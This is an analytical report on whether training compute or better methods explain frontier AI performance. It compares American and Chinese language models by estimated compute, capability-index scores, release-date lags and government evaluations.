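*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) explains how Nvidia made Minitron. Nvidia took a model with 15.6 billion parameters, removed the parts that mattered least, and retrained the rest to imitate the original. The retraining used 94 billion tokens, and 6ND for that step gives 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, the figure in the MIT data. The original model had been trained on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 300 times as much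 as the retraining and six times as much as Flan-UL2.

The same method can make models from one company differ widely in how much compute they need to reach a given score. Minitron 8B scored 63.8% on MMLU, while an earlier Nvidia model of nearly the same size, trained from scratch with about 41 times as much compute, scored 54.7%. Most of this advantage disappears once the compute used to train Minitron's parent model is included. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that making the 8B and 4B models this way reduced the total compute for training them and the parent by a factor of 1.8.

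### The argument that compute decides the frontier

The conclusion about leadership rests on four premises:

1. At a given developer and date, more compute raises scores at a steady rate, 0.79 log-odds for each tenfold increase.
2. The best model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold during the sample, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. At that rate, the growth was worth 2.9 log-odds, more than the whole 2.5 by which the best score rose.
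3. Better methods added much less. Shared progress was worth 0.7 log-odds and the difference between OpenAI and Meta 0.3, while GPT-4.5 itself did worse than the equation predicts.
4. The frontier will go on working this way.

A developer without rapidly growing compute would therefore probably fall behind, however good its methods. Mertens and colleagues apply this to countries as well as companies. They limit the claim to the frontier because they find that better methods have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach weaker capabilities.

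Compute reportedly explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, based on figures of 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of a model's whole score, so they depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. Both figures are consistent with starting from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what either model used in training. Starting from 10²¹ FLOP would lower them to 62% and 84%. Neither pair of figures measures how much of the gap between two rival labs comes from compute.

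### Does the slope measure the effect of compute?

The first premise requires that developers' compute be unrelated to the quality of their methods after accounting for period and developer effects. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the two are usually related, because labs choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Whitfill was discussing an earlier study, but says the problem affects almost all attempts to infer progress in methods from existing models.

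The bias can go either way. If a lab saves its largest runs for its best recipes, part of the recipes' benefit looks like a benefit of compute, and the slope comes out too steep. If a good recipe lets a lab succeed with a smaller run, the slope comes out too flat. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when data size and quality of methods were correlated at 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Developer effects remove the part of this bias that comes from lasting differences between labs, but not the part that comes from a lab choosing which of its own recipes to scale up.

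A single slope also may not fit every scale. Among the larger models the slope is 0.47, and at that rate the 5,000-fold growth in compute would explain 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds rise, leaving a third to other causes.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to argue against treating better algorithms as a fixed multiplier of compute. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as a developer has enough compute to exploit them. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the savings from separate improvements do not simply multiply. Together, the changes they tested reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, while multiplying their separate savings would have given 21.7-fold.

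If the multiplier does grow with scale, the MIT conclusion becomes stronger, because a lab short of compute would also gain less from any new method. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope had changed over time and found no significant change. The estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the standard error on the increase was 0.19, so even a fairly large increase would not have been significant.

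### Did the best models really need 5,000 times more compute?

Part of the 5,000-fold growth comes from the choice of starting point. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Meta released Llama 2, and GPT-4 was far more capable. GPT-4 should have been the best model in the first period, but it is evidently missing from that part of the sample. On Epoch AI's estimates, training compute rose only 18-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which is less than the 41-fold spread among models from one developer. On the study's slope, an 18-fold increase corresponds to about 1 log-odds, compared with 2.9 for the 5,000-fold increase.

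Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Some developers trained much larger models, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly beat the best models from other labs.

GPT-4.5's compute is uncertain, and Mertens and colleagues use a figure about ten times Epoch AI's. Using Epoch AI's figure would not change their result much, since compute would still account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 log-odds gap between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5.

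To avoid relying on guessed compute figures, the paper repeats its analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, scoring 73.2% against Llama 2's 30.2%, a rise of 1.8 log-odds. The paper attributes 1.5 of this to compute, which seems to confirm its main result, but it uses a figure of 10^25.8 FLOP for V3, mistakenly based on total instead of active parameters. Based on active parameters, V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which accounts for just under 0.5 log-odds. Compute would then explain about a quarter of the rise, and better methods the rest. This share could change in a full correction, which would require recalculating compute for every mixture-of-experts model in the data and fitting the slope again.

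### Growth over time and gaps between rivals

Comparing a 5,000-fold growth in compute with a developer factor of 10 or 60 mixes two questions. The growth helps explain why models were better in 2025 than in 2023, but whether one lab can beat another in a given year depends on the gap in compute between them at that time.

That gap is much smaller, about tenfold between the leading American and Chinese developers by the Institute for Progress's estimate. If their final runs differed by the same ratio, the extra compute would add 0.79 log-odds on the study's main slope, or 0.47 on the slope for large models. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile among one developer's models adds 1.27. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could therefore match it with one very good model, though matching it year after year would require a lasting advantage in methods.

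It is unclear whether any lab has such an advantage at the largest scale. The developers with the highest factors trained mostly small models. Mertens and colleagues found that developers with larger models tended to have lower factors, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

Thompson, one of the study's authors, argues in a set of slides, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that labs with less compute will eventually catch up in loss. The slides compare a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with one that spends $1,000 every year. Both benefit from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year and chips that improve 1.4-fold, so the larger developer's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year and the smaller one's about 4-fold. The gap between their losses first widens and then narrows, because each further tenfold increase in compute removes a smaller absolute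 amount of loss.

The timing of the peak depends on the exponent in the scaling law. With 0.154, the value from the Chinchilla study, the gap would peak after a little over three years, when the larger developer has about 70 times as much compute. After ten years the gap would be less than half its peak, although the larger developer would have more than 300,000 times as much compute.

Thompson finds the same pattern when converting loss to benchmark scores. On the log-odds scale of the MIT regression, however, the gap would keep growing as long as the compute ratio does. The two conclusions are compatible if a small absolute difference near the top of a benchmark still matters, for example because it separates a model that can finish a long task from one that fails halfway.

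### After reasoning models

The regression leaves out reasoning models because the data do not include the compute they use while answering. As a result, GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model at the time, represents the frontier of early 2025 in the MIT study. But Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on their capability scale, below the 2.28 of OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale when GPT-4.5 came out.

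Mertens and colleagues, whose data end in March 2025, report that progress at the frontier depends less on compute when they include the ten reasoning models they had excluded, though compute remains the largest factor. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale even though its final training run was probably much smaller than GPT-4.5's. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

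Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception to the trend toward larger training runs. Once post-training takes up a large share of the budget, further progress should again require larger runs, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, the link between final-run compute and frontier progress weakened only temporarily.

The study's other choices seem to matter less. The estimated developer effects stayed similar when Mertens and colleagues replaced the three periods with quarters or a smooth trend, changed the shape of the S-curve, or added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of main developers. Repeating the analysis with 785 models on the mathematics benchmark MATH Level 5 gave similar results at the frontier, where compute's share was 75% for the first top model and 73% for the last. Shared progress was 11-fold, and the spread within developers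 rose to 186-fold. Both benchmarks have definite answers that a program can check, so the repeat does not show that the result holds for long practical tasks. No replication with later models seems to have appeared.

The conclusion about leadership is also broader than the measurement behind it. The regression covers the compute of final training runs, while Mertens and colleagues write about access to compute in general. GPT-5 is evidence against the idea that the largest final run wins, but it doesn't show that compute stopped mattering, because OpenAI found the methods that made GPT-5 possible while its research compute budget was growing. A Chinese lab with a tenth of that budget might match the compute of OpenAI's final run and still find fewer of the methods that make such a run worthwhile.

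## Models of nearly equal training compute, compared

An analyst can compare two models with equal training compute without a reference family or an assumed slope. If the models also came out at about the same time, a difference in their scores shows which lab used its compute better. Few American models qualify, because the American developers that publish enough detail are mostly the ones that release open weights.

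### Ten models at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table lists ten models from Epoch AI's data of August 2026, with estimated training compute between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column adjusts each ECI score to 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The adjustment assumes that scores rise by 14 points a year, the rate at which Epoch AI found the frontier had advanced since the first reasoning models in September 2024.

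| Model (developer) | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Label | Release | ECI (interval) | ECI adjusted for date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, US) | 4.1 | Likely | 5 Apr 2025 | 130.5 (128.0–134.5) | 135.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, China) | 4.8 | Likely | 29 Apr 2025 | 139.6 (134.8–144.4) | 143.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version (China) | 4.0 | Confident | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 (139.4–147.2) | 144.6 |
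| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba, China) | 4.8 | Likely | 25 Jul 2025 | 145.0 (141.9–151.9) | 145.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | 4.9 | Confident | 5 Aug 2025 | 140.6 (135.5–146.6) | 140.6 |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai, China) | 4.4 | Likely | 30 Sep 2025 | 141.0 (132.5–147.5) | 138.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot, China) | 4.2 | Likely | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.1 (143.0–151.6) | 142.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China) | 4.2 | Likely | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.6 (143.6–152.7) | 142.1 |
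| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai, China) | 4.4 | Likely | 22 Dec 2025 | 143.8 (139.6–149.4) | 138.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | 5.8 | Likely | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.4 (145.5–154.7) | 141.7 |

The most closely matched American and Chinese models are gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Their training compute estimates differ by 2% and their release dates by 11 days, and the Qwen model scores 4.4 points higher. Kimi K2 Thinking leads gpt-oss-120b by 5.5 points, but it came out three months later. Adjusting for the later release reduces its lead to 2 points.

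Converting a score gap into a compute gap depends on how many points a model family gains as compute increases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 13.9 points higher than the 8B model and used 32 times as much compute, a gain of about 9.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a gap of 4.4 points corresponds to three times as much compute. Google's Gemma 2 gains only 4.3 points per tenfold increase, so at its rate the same gap corresponds to about ten times as much.

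The gap also changed as Epoch AI refitted its index. Qwen3-235B-Thinking led gpt-oss-120b by 5.6 points in the late 2025 data and by 5.0 in the May 2026 data. Kimi K2 Thinking's lead was 5.4 points in late 2025, 4.8 in May and 5.5 in August. Both models stayed ahead after each refit, although the three versions share many benchmark results.

The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-Thinking overlap. If their errors were independent, Qwen's 4.4-point lead would be uncertain by about 7.5 points either way, so gpt-oss-120b could be the better model. But the two scores probably share some error, and the shared part would largely cancel in the difference. Even GPT-5, whose score Epoch AI fixes at 150, has an interval from 147.3 to 156.3 in the August data, which probably reflects uncertainty about the scale as a whole.

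The yearly rate is less certain than it looks, because the frontier advanced partly through larger training runs. Comparing two DeepSeek models trained with nearly equal compute gives a rough check. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 6.9 points above the January 2025 version of R1, which used slightly less compute and came out ten months earlier, so the gain was about 8 points a year.

With a date adjustment of 14 points a year, the four Chinese companies in the table average 142.1 and the two American ones average 137.9. The gap of about 4 points is 1.4 standard errors, based on how much companies from the same country differ. With an adjustment of 8 points a year, the gap grows to 6 points, or 1.6 standard errors.

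Much of that gap comes from Scout, the only model in the table not trained to reason at length. Without Scout, the only American model left is gpt-oss-120b. At 14 points a year, it is 1.6 points below the Chinese average and about 2 points above both of Z.ai's models.

### Pairs of open models since 2024

Reasoning does not complicate comparisons of earlier models. The next table pairs Chinese and American open models with similar compute and release dates. The last column adjusts for the remaining differences, using 9.3 points per tenfold increase in compute and, for release date, 14 points a year for the reasoning models in the last row and 6 points a year for the rest. The 6-point rate is Epoch AI's figure for models that do not reason at length.

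| Chinese model (10²⁴ FLOP) | American model (10²⁴ FLOP) | Releases | Chinese lead in ECI | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B (3.0) | Gemma 2 27B (2.1) | Jun 2024, Jun 2024 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (7.8) | Llama 3.1 70B (7.9) | Sep 2024, Jul 2024 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (7.8) | Llama 3.3 70B (6.9) | Sep 2024, Dec 2024 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March version (3.3) | Gemma 3 27B (2.3) | Mar 2025, Mar 2025 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
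| DeepSeek-V3, March version (3.3) | Llama 4 Scout (4.1) | Mar 2025, Apr 2025 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (4.8) | gpt-oss-120b (4.9) | Jul 2025, Aug 2025 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

The Chinese model leads in all six pairs, by a median of 3.6 points, equivalent to about 2.4 times as much compute. The most careful match is between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are both dense models of nearly the same size. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates "Confident". Qwen's adjusted lead is 2.8 points, equivalent to about twice the compute.

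These pairs are weaker evidence about the two countries than the six-out-of-six result suggests. Two of the Chinese models appear twice, five of the six American models are open releases from Google and Meta, and none are from Anthropic or xAI. Microsoft's Phi-4 would reverse the result, since it scored 131.0 in December 2024, 2 points above Qwen2.5-72B, with an eighth of the compute. As with Phi-2, though, that compute figure leaves out the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

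### How far apart American labs are

Differences between American labs are often larger than the Chinese lead in those pairs. Five closed American models from 2025 have published compute estimates, all of them uncertain:

| Model (developer) | Compute (FLOP) | Label | Release | ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 17 Feb 2025 | 139.1 (137.0–143.6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 24 Feb 2025 | 141.8 (139.3–147.1) |
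| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 27 Feb 2025 | 137.6 (135.3–143.0) |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 9 Jul 2025 | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) |

On these estimates, Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored 2.9 points lower. Based on Llama 3.1's slope, and after allowing for the four weeks between the two models, GPT-5 was about 12 times as efficient. Grok 3 used more than five times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 11 points lower, although it was half a year older. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

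The labels allow errors so wide that the compute ratio for GPT-5 and Grok 4 could be anywhere from 0.06 to nearly 1,000, if the two errors are independent. The comparison of Grok 3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is somewhat more certain. Claude scored 2.8 points higher with about a tenth of the compute, which makes it about 21 times as efficient, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 550. Part of that advantage comes from Claude's ability to reason for up to 64,000 tokens before answering.

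Models trained with similar amounts of compute sometimes performed similarly. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, for example, came out ten days apart and differ by only 1.5 points.

Open American models trained with similar compute also differ widely in their scores, and their compute is better known. Phi-4 scored 16 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B with slightly less compute. Even after allowing for five months of improvement in methods, that gap is equivalent to a more than 30-fold difference in training compute. On these figures, labs within the United States differ more than the two countries do.

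The Chinese labs' scores are closer together, but Alibaba's two models still average 5.7 points more than Z.ai's in the first table after the date adjustment. That difference is larger than the gap between the countries.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

OpenAI launched the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, in December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a month later. The comparison between them did more than any other to spread the idea that Chinese labs are unusually efficient.

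Epoch AI put R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and offered a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. In the August data, R1's figure drops to 3.5 × 10²⁴. o1 scores 142.7 there and R1 scores 139.7, so R1 came within 3 points of o1 with about a tenth of the compute.

At Llama 3.1's slope, those 3 points correspond to a factor of 2.1 in compute, so R1 is about five times as efficient as o1. At Gemma 2's slope, it is about twice as efficient. Both figures depend on the guess for o1's training compute. If OpenAI used 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁵, the two models would be equally efficient at Llama 3.1's slope. An error of that size is well within the range Epoch AI allows for a Speculative estimate.

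If o1 was built on GPT-4o, DeepSeek's advantage came from a more efficient base model. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, scored 133, and GPT-4o scored about 129. V3 was also seven months newer, so DeepSeek had more time to adopt better pre-training methods. OpenAI gained more from reasoning training, about 14 points from GPT-4o to o1, compared with just under 7 for DeepSeek from V3 to R1.

### The argument for Chinese efficiency

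In its strongest form, the argument that Chinese labs get more from each unit of compute runs as follows:

1. Chinese labs have much less compute than their American rivals, and export controls limit how quickly they can catch up.
2. Their models are still only months behind. AgentWiki, summarising an article in Exponential View, gives a lag of 6 to 8 months and contrasts it with the 2 to 3 years that the difference in compute would predict.
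3. At equal compute, Chinese models score higher. At nearly equal scores, as with R1 and o1, the Chinese model used less compute.
4. Scarcity explains why. Labs that cannot buy more chips have to look for methods that need fewer.
5. Chinese labs are therefore more efficient, and their methods are at least part of the reason.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who makes the fourth point in detail. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group credits Chinese labs with more efficient attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others. He says their algorithms cut the complexity of those calculations by an order of magnitude, while American labs initially used more compute on an inefficient technique.

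According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot attributes its claimed 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency to a form of attention that needs less computation and a change in how information moves between K3's layers. The same article quotes Bank of America analysts, who see K3 as evidence that pre-training at scale and better architecture can still bring step-change gains despite limited compute. Richer labs may prefer methods they already trust, according to Epoch AI, because a failed experiment costs more when the training run is many times larger.

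The lag in the second step does not by itself measure efficiency, but analysts can check the third and fourth steps more directly.

### What equal compute leaves out

The Chinese models in the equal-compute comparisons are usually among their developers' best, but gpt-oss-120b was not among OpenAI's. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which scored 9.4 points higher, and GPT-5 mini, which scored 145.8, slightly above Qwen3-235B-Thinking. OpenAI would therefore have been the more efficient lab if it trained GPT-5 mini with no more than 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fourteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI has not published GPT-5 mini's training compute, and it may have trained the model on outputs of a larger one.

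The compute estimates also miss much of the post-training. Epoch AI lists the same compute for the April and July versions of Qwen3-235B, 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the July version scores 5.3 points higher. DeepSeek-V3 gained 4 points between December 2024 and March 2025 with no change in its listed compute. Work left out of the compute estimate can therefore raise a model's score by as much as the gap between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The estimates can't show whether that work took a lot of compute or was simply well designed.

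Models with nearly equal training compute can have very different designs. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Qwen3 and the model's 22 billion active parameters imply about 36 trillion training tokens, while *Kimi K2* describes a model with more active parameters and less than half as many tokens. Total size differs even more, from about 120 billion parameters in gpt-oss-120b to 1 trillion in Kimi K2. Kimi K2's size helps it recall facts. Because gpt-oss-120b is smaller, it is easier to run on modest hardware, a benefit the ECI does not measure.

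Attention methods are a poor explanation for a higher score at equal compute. Because 6ND leaves out attention, a more efficient method saves chip time without changing the compute estimate. It could raise scores indirectly if the lab uses the saved time for more experiments or longer training documents. Its clearest benefit is reducing the computation needed to handle long texts.

Osmonbekov also quotes Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement company Larridin, who says Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. His comparison is about the price of using a model, which depends on profit margins and model size as well as training efficiency.

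Richer labs have advantages in finding new methods, though scarcity may also push labs to be inventive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. It also notes that richer labs can copy the methods of poorer ones, especially when the poorer lab releases its model openly. An advantage from published engineering methods should therefore fade as rivals adopt them.

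The Chinese lead in the matched pairs could also come from tuning to public benchmarks or from distilling American models. Neither would mean that Chinese labs have better methods for turning compute into general capability.

### Pairs from 2026

Epoch AI's August data list training compute for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not for the American flagships of 2026, so the most informative comparison uses an upper limit. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 eight days before DeepSeek released V4-Pro, and Opus scored 156.3 to V4-Pro's 149.7. Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, but that limit may not apply to Opus 4.7.

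At Llama 3.1's slope, closing the 6.6-point gap would take 5.1 times V4-Pro's compute, or 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Opus 4.7 used less than that, Anthropic was the more efficient lab, but if it used more, up to 10²⁶ FLOP, DeepSeek was more efficient. At Gemma 2's flatter slope, Anthropic would be more efficient for any Opus 4.7 compute below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Among Chinese models, K2.5 performed better for its compute than V4-Pro. V4-Pro came out three months later and used 1.7 times as much compute, but scored only 1.3 points higher. After adjusting for release date and compute, K2.5 was nearly three times as efficient.

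Kimi K3 is harder to compare because Moonshot has not published its token count. Using early benchmark results, scaling01 calculated an unofficial ECI of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), 5.8 points above V4-Pro. The 12 weeks between the releases account for about 3 of those points. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as it used for K2, then K3 took the same compute as V4-Pro, and the remaining 2.6 points would make K3 about twice as efficient. If it trained K3 on as many tokens as V4-Pro, then K3 took twice the compute, and its efficiency advantage would disappear.

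thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, leans towards the second reading, arguing that K3's practical performance may be about what its size would have predicted. The choice of tests matters as well. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) finds K3 strongest in web development, coding and complex agent tasks and less impressive in ordinary text chat.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would compare models that each lab built with its best methods and released within a few weeks of one another. Each lab would disclose the compute used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, including the compute used to generate any text that came from another company's model. Testers would use private questions and give every model the same compute limit per answer. They would test models of several sizes from each lab to see whether the difference stays the same as compute grows. The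 labs would also have to disclose how much compute they used for experiments if the test were to compare their research as well as their final training methods.

Even if labs disclosed everything, chance variation between models would make the countries hard to compare. In the MIT data, a model's efficiency typically differs from its developer's average by a factor of 4.3. If current models vary as much and each counts as an independent result, detecting a twofold difference in efficiency between the countries at two standard errors would take about 35 models from each, and detecting a fivefold difference would take about seven. Epoch AI's August data include only two American models trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and only one of them is a reasoning model.

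## Turning a lag in months into a difference in efficiency

Closely matched pairs of models are scarce because American labs rarely disclose training compute. But analysts can calculate a lag in months for any model using only benchmark scores and release dates, and that lag is indirect evidence about efficiency. If a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute is only a few months behind, its methods may be better. How much better depends on how quickly the leader is improving, and estimates of that speed differ widely.

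### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present capability. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower is expected to need to reach the leader's present capability, so it requires a forecast. According to scaling01, people who discuss "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking lag.

Labs release models weeks or months apart, so a follower's score rarely equals any of the leader's scores. An analyst can count the lag from the leader's next stronger model, which gives the shortest lag, or from its next weaker one, which gives the longest. An analyst can also fit a smooth trend to each side's best models and measure the gap between the trends in months. This depends less on any single release but can hide a sudden change of pace.

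DeepSeek-R1's lag depends heavily on whether we measure it backward or forward from the model's release. In Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025, R1 has an ECI of 139.3. OpenAI's o1, at 142.3, came out 34 days before R1, and o1-mini, at 136.4, came out 130 days before it. R1 was therefore between 1.1 and 4.3 months behind, and linear interpolation between the two OpenAI models gives 2.7 months. Chinese labs did not pass o1 until six months after R1's release, when Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July 2025.

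Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. American developers made every model at the frontier during that time. The longest lag is probably that of DeepSeek-V2, which came out 14 months after GPT-4 and nearly matched it.

A lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by one month every month between releases. Qwen3-235B-Thinking was 3.3 to 4 months behind when Alibaba released it in July 2025. The best Chinese score had barely changed by November, when Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost the same and was 6.7 to 7.4 months behind.

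### Kimi K3

Estimates of the lag varied unusually widely after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol seven days earlier, and K3 beat it on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts K3's results with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the gap at a couple of weeks. It cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of six to eight months.

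In the days after the release, scaling01 calculated the lag in several ways:

| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 (central estimate 1.5) |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 (central estimate 5.3) |
| Preliminary ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 (7.1 to 10.6) |
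| Forward-looking, Z.ai's own trend | 8.8 (6.6 to 12.5) |
| Forward-looking, trend for all Chinese labs | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) |

The two indexes disagree mainly because they give weight to different skills. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at both. It is much weaker at research-level mathematics, and on FrontierMath it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty.

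K3's preliminary ECI of 155.5 is uncertain too, partly because some of the results behind it come from Moonshot itself. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace the 90% interval for K3's score is 3.7 months wide. Before Epoch's results were available, scaling01 had converted K3's Artificial Analysis score into an ECI of 158.3, which would make the lag more than two months shorter.

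The forward-looking figures measure how long Chinese labs will need to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimated to have an ECI of 161. The Chinese trend reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview but less than eight months after K3's release. By the definition used here, the forward-looking lag at K3's release was closer to eight months. The three forward-looking estimates assume that trends stay linear.

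The indexes also imply different long-run outcomes. If the Artificial Analysis trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI trends they never catch up. thezvi put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and thought Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training than pre-training.

### Tests by the American and British governments

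The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones. It then rated Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2025).

CAISI (2026) was the first of these evaluations to quantify the lag, and it found DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind. Its method is similar to the ECI's but uses results on individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It fixed the set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them are not public.

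V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old. CAISI also found little difference between V4-Pro and Opus 4.6 on well-known public tests. V4-Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 91% for Opus, and was one to five points ahead on all three mathematics tests. But V4-Pro scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, and 46% to Opus's 63% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

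CAISI's overall ratings imply that Opus 4.6 had about three times V4-Pro's odds of solving a typical task, and GPT-5.5 about 14 times. The difference between public and private tests could reflect tuning to public benchmarks, but the private tests also cover different skills. Epoch AI's index supports CAISI's estimate of the lag, with V4-Pro at 149.7 and GPT-5 at 150 in its August data.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months. However, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

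Kimi K3 has had a narrower official test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares K3 with GLM-5.2 and the American models that are strongest at cyberattacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
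| Tasks in which the model gained full control over what code the target runs | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The assessment does not estimate the lag in months, but the other CAISI reports suggest a lower limit. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the benchmark behind the second row. GPT-5.5, which CAISI had already tested by 1 May, scored about 41%. If the two sets of results are comparable, K3 was at least two and a half months behind at developing exploits.

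Official estimates suggest that the lag has shortened. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Those figures cover open models from any country.

### Figures from autumn 2026

Most of the newer headline figures are hard to compare with these lags. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June. Converting these score differences to months would require knowing how quickly the leader's score was rising.

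The four-month lag in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* comes from a Mozilla report. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned that export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

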